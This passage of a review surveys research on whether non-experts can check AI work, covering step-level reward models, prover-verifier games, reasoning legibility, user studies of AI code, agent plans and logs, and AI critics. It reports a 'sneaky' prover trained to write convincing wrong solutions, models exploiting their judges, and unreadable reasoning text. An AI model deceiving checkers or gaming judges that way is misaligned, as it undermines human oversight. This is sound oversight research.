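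The researchers trained one reward model on each kind of feedback. The process model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. A single doubtful step can therefore give a solution a low score. For example, a five-step solution with four steps at 0.98 and one at 0.10 would score about 0.09. A language model then wrote many solutions to each of 500 challenging problems, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The process model's picks were right 78.2% of the time, clearly more often than the outcome model's. On recent school and competition exams, the process model's picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model's and 61.3% for a majority vote among the solutions.

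Lightman and colleagues did not train the language model on these scores. Their result shows that feedback on steps makes it easier to choose among existing solutions. They also expected it to make models' reasoning easier to interpret, but did not test this on readers.

Paid workers gave the feedback by marking each step as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels. To join the main phase, a worker had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers kept inserting test questions afterwards and removed workers whose label quality dropped too far.

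The researchers also showed these workers the correct final answer, which a user lacks, because it could clear up the workers' own misunderstandings. In the main phase, 87% of the solutions ended in a wrong answer, since the researchers had deliberately picked convincing failures. A worker could therefore usually tell that a solution contained an error and only had to find the first one, whereas a user must first decide whether there is an error at all.

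Step-by-step feedback can therefore help a user who knows no mathematics, but only because the labellers knew enough to judge the steps. If the tax chatbot's labellers don't know that the deduction no longer exists, they will mark that step as correct, and the training will reward the error.

Developers have since found ways to avoid most human labelling. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), step labels now come mostly from people or from sampled continuations. With sampled continuations, a model completes a partial solution many times, and a step counts as good if the completions often reach the right answer, which must already be known. *LeanPRM* instead derives its labels from formal proof checking, which requires a person or program to translate the argument into a formal language.

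Another option is to have an AI model label the steps. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which studies models that search for documents before answering, the researchers checked 50 reasoning chains by hand and agreed with the AI's labels 84% of the time. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. The researchers had to judge whether a piece of reasoning added useful information, which is partly a matter of opinion, but the labels were still least dependable for the steps that a non-expert most needs someone else to check. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that when a trained model judges the steps, the model being scored can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

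### Training solutions to be checkable

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make solutions easier to check without labelling the steps. They first trained a model on school arithmetic problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each question in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. These judges made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions, according to OpenAI, where the researchers worked.

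The researchers' remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover has two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. As a "sneaky" prover, it should write wrong solutions that also convince the verifier. The verifier should accept the first kind and reject the second. Training goes in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of all earlier rounds.
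2. The prover practises both roles against this verifier. A solution that convinces the verifier less than average earns a penalty. A more convincing one gains points if it fits the role and loses points if it doesn't.
3. The new solutions, including the successful deceptions, join the verifier's examples for the next round.

Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its errors became subtler. In one late example, two flatmates paint 1,150 square feet of wall with paint that costs $50 a gallon, and each gallon covers 400 square feet. The solution is orderly and explains each step, but it gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This error raises the number of gallons they must buy from three to four, and each flatmate's share of the cost from $75 to $100.

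To test the effect on people, the researchers collected almost 16,000 judgments from 75 contractors, who again had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model, and many more of them were correct. But the helpful prover remained less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

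They also report that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

The game only worked when the verifier was neither too weak nor too strong. When the verifier was one ten-thousandth the size of the prover, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. The researchers suspect that a verifier below some level of ability cannot check the work at all. The same may be true of people. Everyone in this study could do school arithmetic, and clearer writing helped them do it faster. A clearer tax calculation would help a reader find the line with the abolished deduction, but the reader would still have to know that the deduction had been abolished. The training also needs problems with known answers,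 so it can't be applied directly where nobody knows the answer yet.

The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and having another rewrite the solution for readers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) develops this idea by first training a solver for correctness alone, then training a "translator" to turn its solutions into a form that less capable systems can check. The reader then sees an argument written after the problem was solved, which can be enough for a proof but not for a diagnosis.

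### When training checks only the answer

Much of the recent progress in reasoning models comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and scores it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. No human rater has to be persuaded, so the training doesn't directly favour persuasive errors. It also doesn't directly push the model to write steps that people can read.

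Some models' reasoning text has become hard to read. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) compared 14 models and found that DeepSeek R1 and two others often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then returned to coherent prose in the final answer. Claude models were notably more legible. Companies rarely disclose how they train the reasoning text, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a model's reasoning stayed readable on its own or because its developers intervened.

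To look for the cause, Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained three small models on school word problems, either by rewarding correct answers or by having them imitate worked solutions. Other AI models then read part of each solution, without the question, and guessed its final answer. For two of the three models, the readers did worse with the text from reward training. The exception was a model that could solve many of the problems before training. Sullivan and Koller conclude that the language drifts when a model has to discover new ways of solving problems, which is also when reward training is most valuable. They tested only one set of problems, on models far smaller than commercial ones.

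Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting the drift limits the reward a model can earn, and conclude that keeping reasoning readable must reduce performance at the frontier. The proof does not establish this, because their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the steps. The measure grows without limit as a model stops giving the wrong answers that people sometimes give. A model could therefore drift far by this measure while its steps remained perfectly clear, as they partly acknowledge.

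Experiments also suggest that training need not make reasoning harder to check, at least on simpler tasks. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured whether an outside AI model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. After training that rewarded correct answers, the outside model found this harder on 17 of 40 tasks. When a model learned to manipulate grids of numbers, for example, its accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results to check. Adding a reward for reasoning that was enough to reach the answer, and that the model actually used, reversed the decline and kept the gains in accuracy. Training first on a small number of good worked solutions also helped.

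The size of the problem depends on how researchers measure it. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for correctness alone lowered an AI rater's legibility score by only 2.1 points, and the paper's own method scored 94.1. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts length, repetition and changes of direction, and tests whether a weaker model can continue the reasoning. None of these measures shows whether a person could find an error. The most direct evidence on people is still the 45-second arithmetic checks, which involved a model from 2024.

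Most users of commercial systems would not notice such a decline, because they see a summary, which can be clear even when the reasoning behind it is muddled or partly unreadable. If developers train the summaries on users' approval, the remaining errors will tend to be ones users don't notice.

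## Checking procedures, code and data analyses

A user can run an AI-written program as well as read it, as the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' programming task did. This is the main advantage of checking a procedure (a sequence of actions) over checking a derivation. But a procedure can go wrong even if every step looks right.

Suppose someone asks a model how to speed up her phone, and it tells her to erase the phone, sign in again and restore her latest backup. Each step is sensible, but the sequence is incomplete if she has never made a backup. It doesn't fit her situation if her employer owns the phone and blocks personal backups. It may also fail only when she tries it, because the sign-in code goes to a number she no longer uses. She couldn't learn of these problems from the three steps alone.

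A non-expert could try an AI's phone procedure on an old phone first. If she tries it on her only phone and it fails, she could lose all her photos. A trial is therefore a good check only when failure does little harm and the person can tell that the procedure has failed. She would notice a crash, for example, but might not notice a wrong total on a bill.

### Five stages of checking a program

To find and fix a hidden fault by trying out a program, a person must decide to check, look at the right risk, produce evidence that would show the fault, recognise the fault in the result, and correct it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) traced how far people got through these steps. Their 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, all knew at least the basics of Python, a programming language. Six rated themselves as beginners, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced.

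Each participant used an AI coding agent to write six short pieces of code. The researchers arranged for two of the six to be correct, two to fail an automatic check, and two to pass the check despite containing an injected error, which they call a silent defect. Code had to pass the check before participants could hand it in, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

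The researchers obtained results for 71 tasks with a silent defect. The table shows how many reached each stage and why the others stopped there.

| Stage | Tasks | Why some went no further |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | 6 relied on the automatic check alone |
| Checked further | 65 | 23 involved only general checks |
| Examined a relevant risk | 40 | 5 examined a risk unrelated to the defect |
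| Produced revealing evidence | 35 | 5 did not recognise what it showed |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 4 did not manage to fix it |
| Fixed the defect | 26 | |

Participants fixed another two defects without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28 of 71, or 39%.

One task was to add up members' bills from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds, as if they were cancellations, instead of subtracting them. A member who paid $60 and got it all back should have a total of zero, but the code would give $60. Rerunning the example in the instructions might not reveal this error. Testing a cancelled charge is sensible but would not reveal it either, because the code is right to ignore cancelled charges. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the error to a participant who knew that the total should be zero.

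A bookkeeper who can't read Python might well think of that test. The participants did best on this task, fixing the defect in 9 of 12 attempts. They fixed only 1 of 12 in a timetable task. The code there was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged a class ending at 10:00 with one starting at 10:00. To find that defect, a participant had to think of testing two back-to-back classes. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

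Participants failed to fix 43 defects, and for 34 of them they had made no check that could have revealed the defect. When they had evidence of a defect, they usually recognised and fixed it. Telling people to check the AI's work would probably have helped little, since in 92% of tasks they already did more than the researchers required. They needed to know what to test. One participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, although the instructions said that capitals should not matter. When the participant tried mixing them, the code failed. Others asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for.

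Skill seems to have mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The beginner and advanced groups were tiny, but chance wouldn't easily explain the trend. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. Someone who can't program would presumably do worse than the beginners on most of these tasks, though a few defects, like the one with refunds, depend more on everyday knowledge.

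### Confidence and the second round

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had actually performed. In the second round of three tasks, participants fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They were no more likely to check beyond the automatic test, but they examined a relevant risk in 63% of tasks, up from 50%, and found evidence of the defect in 57%, up from 42%. When they had such evidence, they recognised the defect in 19 of 20 cases, compared with 11 of 15 in the first round.

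Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that participants chose better checks and interpreted the results better, but the evidence is stronger for interpretation. After allowing for differences between tasks, the rises in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant, but the rises in examining relevant risks and producing evidence were not. Every participant saw the results of the first round, so we can't tell whether that feedback or practice caused the improvement.

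In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The average confidence rating barely changed after they had seen their mistakes in the first round. Time spent was a better guide to whether they had fixed a defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair.

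A visible failure may make people more careful for a short while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the automatic check had failed. When they had completed one correct task in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. That second group had only six people, so the result is only suggestive. If it holds, people using a reliable system would be less alert to its errors, because long runs of correct answers would separate the visible failures.

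### Deciding to check, and checking the check

People in a laboratory know that someone is watching how they work. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users beforehand, who described checking less when they were short of time, when little was at stake, or when the AI had been doing well. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (Hora, Montandon and Petrillo, 2026) examined 335 public software projects whose owners described them as "vibe-coded", meaning that they had told an AI what they wanted and let it write the code, often without fully understanding the result. Only 53% of the projects contained any automated tests, compared with about 90% of popular projects. Popular projects have more users and more at stake, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of AI. The share of vibe-coded projects with tests was also rising, and reached 72% in late 2026.

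Professionals also let defects through. Latif, Raihan and colleagues surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), and all but one said they had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. This doesn't show how often it happens, because a developer who had done it once would count. The more worrying result for oversight is that 93% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards.

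A user who doesn't know what to test can ask the AI to write the tests, but then he has to judge whether those tests are correct. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) examined how well 86 Python programmers could do this. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and reports an error if it isn't. Participants saw a short program, which they could assume was correct, and an AI-written assertion about it. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and were about equally confident in both cases.

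One of the programs returns the items that two lists share, without duplicates. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. An incorrect assertion about this program looked plausible but required two 1s, so it would have rejected the correct result. Explanations in plain language did not help overall. Participants made worse judgments with bad explanations than with good ones, and bad explanations made them more confident than no explanation did.

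It is also not enough for the agent's own tests to pass. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests how well coding agents add features to a program in successive stages. In 73.8% of stages, the agent's tests passed at the end. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the researchers' hidden tests, hardly more than the 50.4% for all stages, so a user who saw the agent's tests pass would have learned almost nothing about whether the code was right.

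### Reviewing a plan before it runs

Some systems let the user approve a plan before the agent acts. This seems to suit non-experts, who can read a plan for booking a flight more easily than the code that books it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks. The researchers randomly assigned whether each person could edit the agent's plans and whether they could approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out.

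Three of the initial plans were sound and three were flawed. Before the agent began, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The table shows the answers of the 63 participants who could change neither the plan nor the agent's actions, and how often the agent then got the task right.

| Task | Initial plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
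| Make two currency trades | Puts both trades in one step | 89% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | Omits finding the full card number | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Adds an unnecessary last step | 90% | 44% |
| Change a weekly alarm | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

People trusted the flawed plans almost as often as the sound ones, on average 86% of the time compared with 87%. The flawed plans misled people, He and colleagues suggest, because they were clearly organised and covered most of what the user had asked for.

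The clearest case is the currency plan, which told the agent to log in and then, as a single main step, to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The agent could perform only one action for each main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Even an expert in currency trading could miss this error, because finding it requires knowing how the software carries out a plan. He et al. explained the one-action rule in a tutorial, but most participants did not apply it.

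The other two flawed plans are weaker evidence of misplaced trust. The credit-card plan was missing a step, yet the agent reached the right result 78% of the time. He and colleagues nevertheless counted everyone who trusted it as mistaken, although their question was about the outcome. The plan for the trip to Japan, by contrast, was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request, an error that reading the plan carefully could not have prevented.

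Letting people edit the plans helped in some cases and hurt in others. In the currency task, about one person in ten split the overloaded step and got both trades made, which nobody managed without editing. But in the alarm task, the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan and then had to leave the agent to run it. Across all six tasks, the agent succeeded 54% of the time with no human involvement, 47% when people could only edit the plan, and 56% when they could also correct its actions. These overall differences were not statistically significant. People who took part in both stages found the work more demanding.

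Correcting actions as they happened helped most with the trip to Japan, where success rose from 6% to 23%. Users could by then compare an actual itinerary with the request, but most still accepted the wrong one. In the currency task, people who noticed a missing trade during execution couldn't add it, because the system did not allow new steps once the agent had started.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model already old in 2025, so its success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The finding about trust may still apply, since newer models also write orderly plans. It suggests that a user should be able to return to the plan after seeing what the agent does with it.

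Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, describe developers overseeing agents at several stages, by setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming intermediate steps shortened tasks by about 14%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Neither figure shows that people catch errors, since a person can confirm a wrong step as quickly as a right one.

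### Reviewing what an agent has done

Afterwards, the user can look through a record of the agent's actions, often with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, an agent had to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year. Participants could watch the agent, correct it and try again, but 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

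The most common mistake, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent estimated the price for a child when it could not find it. Only three participants noticed, and none of those three arrived at the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price. The researchers did not count this as an error, but it would have made the answer wrong for a local family. Only two people noticed the assumption.

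In the next study, participants judged an agent's finished tasks using different summaries. They caught 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's actions, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so part of the gap may be because the errors in the second set were easier to catch. But the participants' comments support the idea that a flowchart draws attention to the agent's method, which can be reasonable even when the agent has copied the wrong price. People who accepted a wrong answer often gave the method as their reason, including one who wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable".

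The researchers then expanded the full record with requirements, assumptions and links to the relevant screenshots. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with this version and 73% with the ordinary record, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each version, and that the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the expanded version and 3.6 with the ordinary record.

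The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to this. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's record listed it as complete, even if it wasn't. A list like this can give a non-expert guidance on what to check, which most of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* lacked. But marking requirements as complete also gives users a reason not to check them.

### Judging a data analysis from a description

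A data analysis is harder to test than a program that adds up bills. Running the code again will produce the same result, but it won't show whether the method suited the question. Many users also never see the code and have to judge the analysis from a description of what the AI did and found.

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested how well people in marketing, sales and business development could find errors in data analyses. All had a university degree and used marketing data at work, but none had professional experience in programming or data science. In the first survey, ten people each read descriptions of eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from an imaginary television company, and listed whatever was wrong or missing. The researchers had checked that the descriptions matched the code.

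The researchers also gave participants good reason to be suspicious. In a highlighted note with each task, they warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. They required participants to restate the AI's method in their own words, and paid the three best performers a $6 bonus on top of the $8 in pay.

Participants found real flaws, including technical ones. In one task, the AI had to find out how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. In another, the AI recommended a forecasting model because its "mean squared error" was about 134 million, lower than that of the alternative. This is the average of the squared forecasting errors, so a typical error is around its square root, 11,600. Whether that is acceptable depends on the usual size of sales, which the description did not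 include. One participant, a chief marketing officer, objected that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

They missed other flaws that their own work should have helped them see. Most did not notice that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales ignored holidays. Nobody objected when the AI looked for the best level of advertising only within the range the company had already tried, although spending more is an obvious option. Nobody named the variables that the AI should have added to predict sales. As in the moral scenarios, people were better at spotting errors in what the AI wrote than at noticing what it had left out.

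A second survey of 18 people tested two changes to the descriptions. Setting out the method as separate steps helped people notice the price range, and eight of nine now did. When the researchers also listed two alternatives to each step, only four of nine noticed it. The alternatives were often technical, such as other ways to measure forecasting error, and may have distracted people from a simple flaw. On four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, even though the alternatives did not point to them. Perhaps seeing that the AI had made choices encouraged people to question it. With nine people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance.

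Virk and Liu conclude that business users can't reliably catch the flaws in such analyses. No flaw was obvious to everyone in the first survey, and all ten participants missed some that could lead to a bad decision. Lack of technical knowledge can't fully explain this, since many of the flaws could be spotted without it, and the warnings and bonus make simple overconfidence a less likely explanation. Virk and Liu think the main difficulty was applying familiar knowledge in an unfamiliar technical setting. A marketing manager knows that holidays affect sales, but may not think of it while reading about regression models. Some participants also had little interest in the method and wanted charts and recommendations.

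The conclusion is reasonable for people working alone from a written description, but the surveys don't provide a general detection rate. The researchers decided what counted as a flaw, and analysts might disagree about some of their examples, such as not adding a variable for the delayed effect of advertising. They did not give the same descriptions to professional analysts, who might have missed some of the flaws too. They also mention invalid criticisms but don't count them. One manager, for example, wanted to use more of the data for testing the model than for building it, which is the reverse of normal practice. A company that acted on every objection would therefore have made some of its analyses worse.

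## Whether AI assistants, critics and debates help the checker

A marketing manager who can't tell whether an analysis is sound could question the AI that produced it, ask a second model to look for flaws, or have two models debate the analysis in front of her. With this help, she doesn't have to find every error alone. But she still has to decide whether the analysis is sound, so she has to judge the help as well as the analysis.

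### Questioning an unreliable model

Researchers often test such aids by sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task at which a model's ability falls between that of most people and that of experts. Non-experts then do the task with the model and the aid, but without help from experts. Afterwards, the researchers use experts or known answers to measure how well the non-experts did. This puts the non-experts in the position of someone supervising an AI on work that nobody can check, while the researchers can still find their mistakes.

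*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* describes an early experiment of this kind, in which the aid was conversation with a chatbot. Five people answered 100 exam questions from MMLU, a set of four-option questions from high-school to professional level. Another five answered 100 questions about short stories, with five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants could ask the chatbot anything and restart the conversation at any point before choosing an answer. They later answered a different 100 questions without the chatbot.

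| | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants and the chatbot did much better together than either did alone. Some participants asked the chatbot for facts and definitions before showing it the question, so that a wrong answer would not influence them. Some asked whether each option was true or false in a separate conversation, then compared the replies. For questions about the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

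The percentages for people come from only four participants per task, because the researchers left out one person from each group. Those two had scored 84% and 89% alone, well above the model, so they hardly counted as non-experts. The experiment was also easier than real supervision in one way, because the researchers revealed the correct answer after every question.

### When people know less than the model

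In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested aids on people who knew very little about the questions. In their first study, 192 participants answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban. For each question, they guessed, questioned GPT-3.5, and then gave a final answer. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it.

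Participants improved from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answers. Those who read arguments for both options scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments did help on the questions the model got wrong. In the entrance-exam study, too, people who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers.

Participants correctly answered 72 (38%) of the 192 questions that the model had answered wrongly. In 20 of these cases, the chatbot had changed its answer during the conversation and argued for the correct option. In another 40, or about a fifth of the 192, participants reached the right answer by getting the chatbot to contradict itself, piecing the answer together from its replies, or both. Some of these methods would fail against a model that was wrong but consistent.

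For the second study, the researchers paid 106 freelancers at least $840 each to work through 48 such questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer written by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For example, when the task was to choose between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral, the list suggested looking up the exact meanings of the two verbs.

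The lists of suggested questions did not help overall. People who had them scored 73%, and people who didn't scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better lists might have worked.

Doing their own research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants may have become surer of the whole answer each time they confirmed one of its claims. But a wrong answer, like the diagnosis of heartburn, can contain many true claims.

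Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two beat all 106 people in the main study. People who saw GPT-4's answers had scores much closer together, with an average close to GPT-4's own accuracy. Perhaps seeing the answers helped weaker researchers and held back stronger ones, but ten people are too few to establish this.

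### Why the two experiments disagree

The participants in the 2022 experiment scored 57.2% unaided, which corresponds to knowing about 43% of the answers after the same correction for guessing as for GPQA. A participant could answer those questions herself and copy the model on the other 57%, where it is right 57.2% of the time. She would then score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, without catching any of the model's errors, which is close to the 75.4% that participants scored with the model.

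The near match is partly luck, since the model was probably weaker on questions that people found hard. But it shows that people could get this result without any skill at judging the model's reasoning. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, the initial 55% on two-option questions corresponds to knowing only 10% of the answers and guessing the rest. The same strategy would then give 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.75, or 77.5%, barely more than the 75% from copying every answer.

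Recchia and colleagues proposed this explanation after reanalysing the 2022 data. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people probably asked more about the questions they found difficult. The researchers accept that their explanation doesn't cover the stories, where participants could look up a quotation in the text without special knowledge.

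The strategy also works less well as models improve, because there are fewer questions on which the person knows something that the model doesn't. A non-expert reading about an unfamiliar subject already has little knowledge that the model lacks.

### Help that spreads the model's errors

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem on a much larger scale in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collecting 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks included recognising when a chatbot was lying, deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and answering factual questions. At least three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the committee's verdict.

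Some people worked unaided. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order and with no sign of which one the model preferred. For a third group, Google's Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. It then combined the answers into a final response for the person to review.

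Committees were right on 62.5% of items without help, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. Neither kind of help changed the average much, but a model's candidate answers lowered committee accuracy on items that the model got wrong when it answered alone. Accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet got wrong, and from 36.2% to 21.8% on those Gemini got wrong.

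The averages don't show this because committees did better on the items that the model got right. The next table gives the results for Sonnet, which was right 65.3% of the time, as correct verdicts per 1,000 items.

| | Model right (653 items) | Model wrong (347 items) | All 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee alone | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| Committee with candidate answers | 546 | 71 | 617 |

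With help, the committee gave 48 more correct verdicts on items the model got right and 56 fewer on items the model got wrong. The loss matters more to someone overseeing the model, because those 56 verdicts would have corrected its errors, while the 48 only repeat its answers. If a supervisor always knew whether to believe the committee or the model, she could get 780 items right with unaided committees (the model's 653 plus 127 that only the committee got right) but only 724 with assisted ones (653 plus 71).

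Committees recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, but 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They collected data from the groups in separate rounds and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in ability. But a difference in ability alone would probably have moved accuracy in the same direction whether the model was right or wrong. Instead, with both kinds of help, accuracy rose where the model was right and fell where it was wrong, as it would if people copied the model's suggestions. On some factual questions, the model could search the web when it answered alone but not when it assisted people, so the suggestions people saw were not always the answers that the researchers scored as the model's.

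In the task about lying chatbots, when Sonnet's top choice was wrong but another candidate answer on the list was right, people picked the right one only 11% of the time. Candidate answers can help in other tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently.

Unaided people are worth consulting because they make different mistakes from a model. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, so a few people with no special training offered a more independent opinion than a second model did. But it was hard to tell when to believe them. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and kinds of help, and even the best rule for deciding whom to believe in each combination averaged 0.3 points below using whichever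 source was better.

Shi and colleagues recommend trying help that provides evidence without a verdict. They cite earlier work in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw its search results but not its conclusion. Another option is to ask people for their own judgment before they see any advice. Some participants in the 2022 experiment did something similar on their own by asking for facts before mentioning the question.

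### Critics that point out errors

A critic is a model that reads an answer and lists what is wrong with it. In principle this suits a non-expert, who would only have to judge suspected errors instead of finding them.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained an AI critic to find bugs in computer code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into AI-written programs and describe each one. The programmers, who knew where the bug was, then rated several critiques of the altered program. The researchers used these ratings to train the critic by RLHF. The critic produced quotations from the program, each with a comment on the problem.

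One program was supposed to open only files in a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's address began with those characters. The critic objected that someone could give another folder a similar name. A reader who has never programmed can confirm this, since the address "/safedir2/passwords" begins with "/safedir" but leads to a different folder. The critic also warned about symlinks, which are files that point to other locations. The reader would have to know how symlinks work to judge that objection.

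The critic caught more of the inserted bugs than programmers did, although the programmers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of 50 minutes on each program. When programmers started from the critic's comments and could delete or add to them, their reviews covered more of the serious problems than reviews they wrote alone, and contained fewer invented bugs than the critic's reviews. But these joint reviews were no more complete than the critic's. The programmers mainly contributed by removing false alarms.

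A non-expert would find it difficult to judge an AI critic's claims. Even experienced programmers agreed less about the quality of a critique when they had no description of a known bug to compare it with. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones, so a critic that made fewer claims to avoid false ones would miss more real bugs.

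The researchers also tried the critic on chatbot answers that a first rater had marked flawless, most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater lowered the answer's rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when raters looked again without a critique. The critic's reports were therefore worth reading, but about three-quarters of them did not reveal a serious fault.

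### Tools that mark doubtful steps

Other tools highlight steps in the displayed reasoning that may be wrong. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes one called ReasonDiag. It splits the text into sentences and works out which earlier sentences each one depends on. It compares factual claims with web search results. For logical steps, it translates the sentences into formulas and has a program test whether the conclusion follows.

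The researchers illustrate the two checks with a question about how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. If the reasoning gives 1992 as the launch year and then subtracts 1992 from 2025, the subtraction follows from the sentence before it, but the web search shows the date is wrong. ReasonDiag marks the false date and draws lines to the later steps that depend on it.

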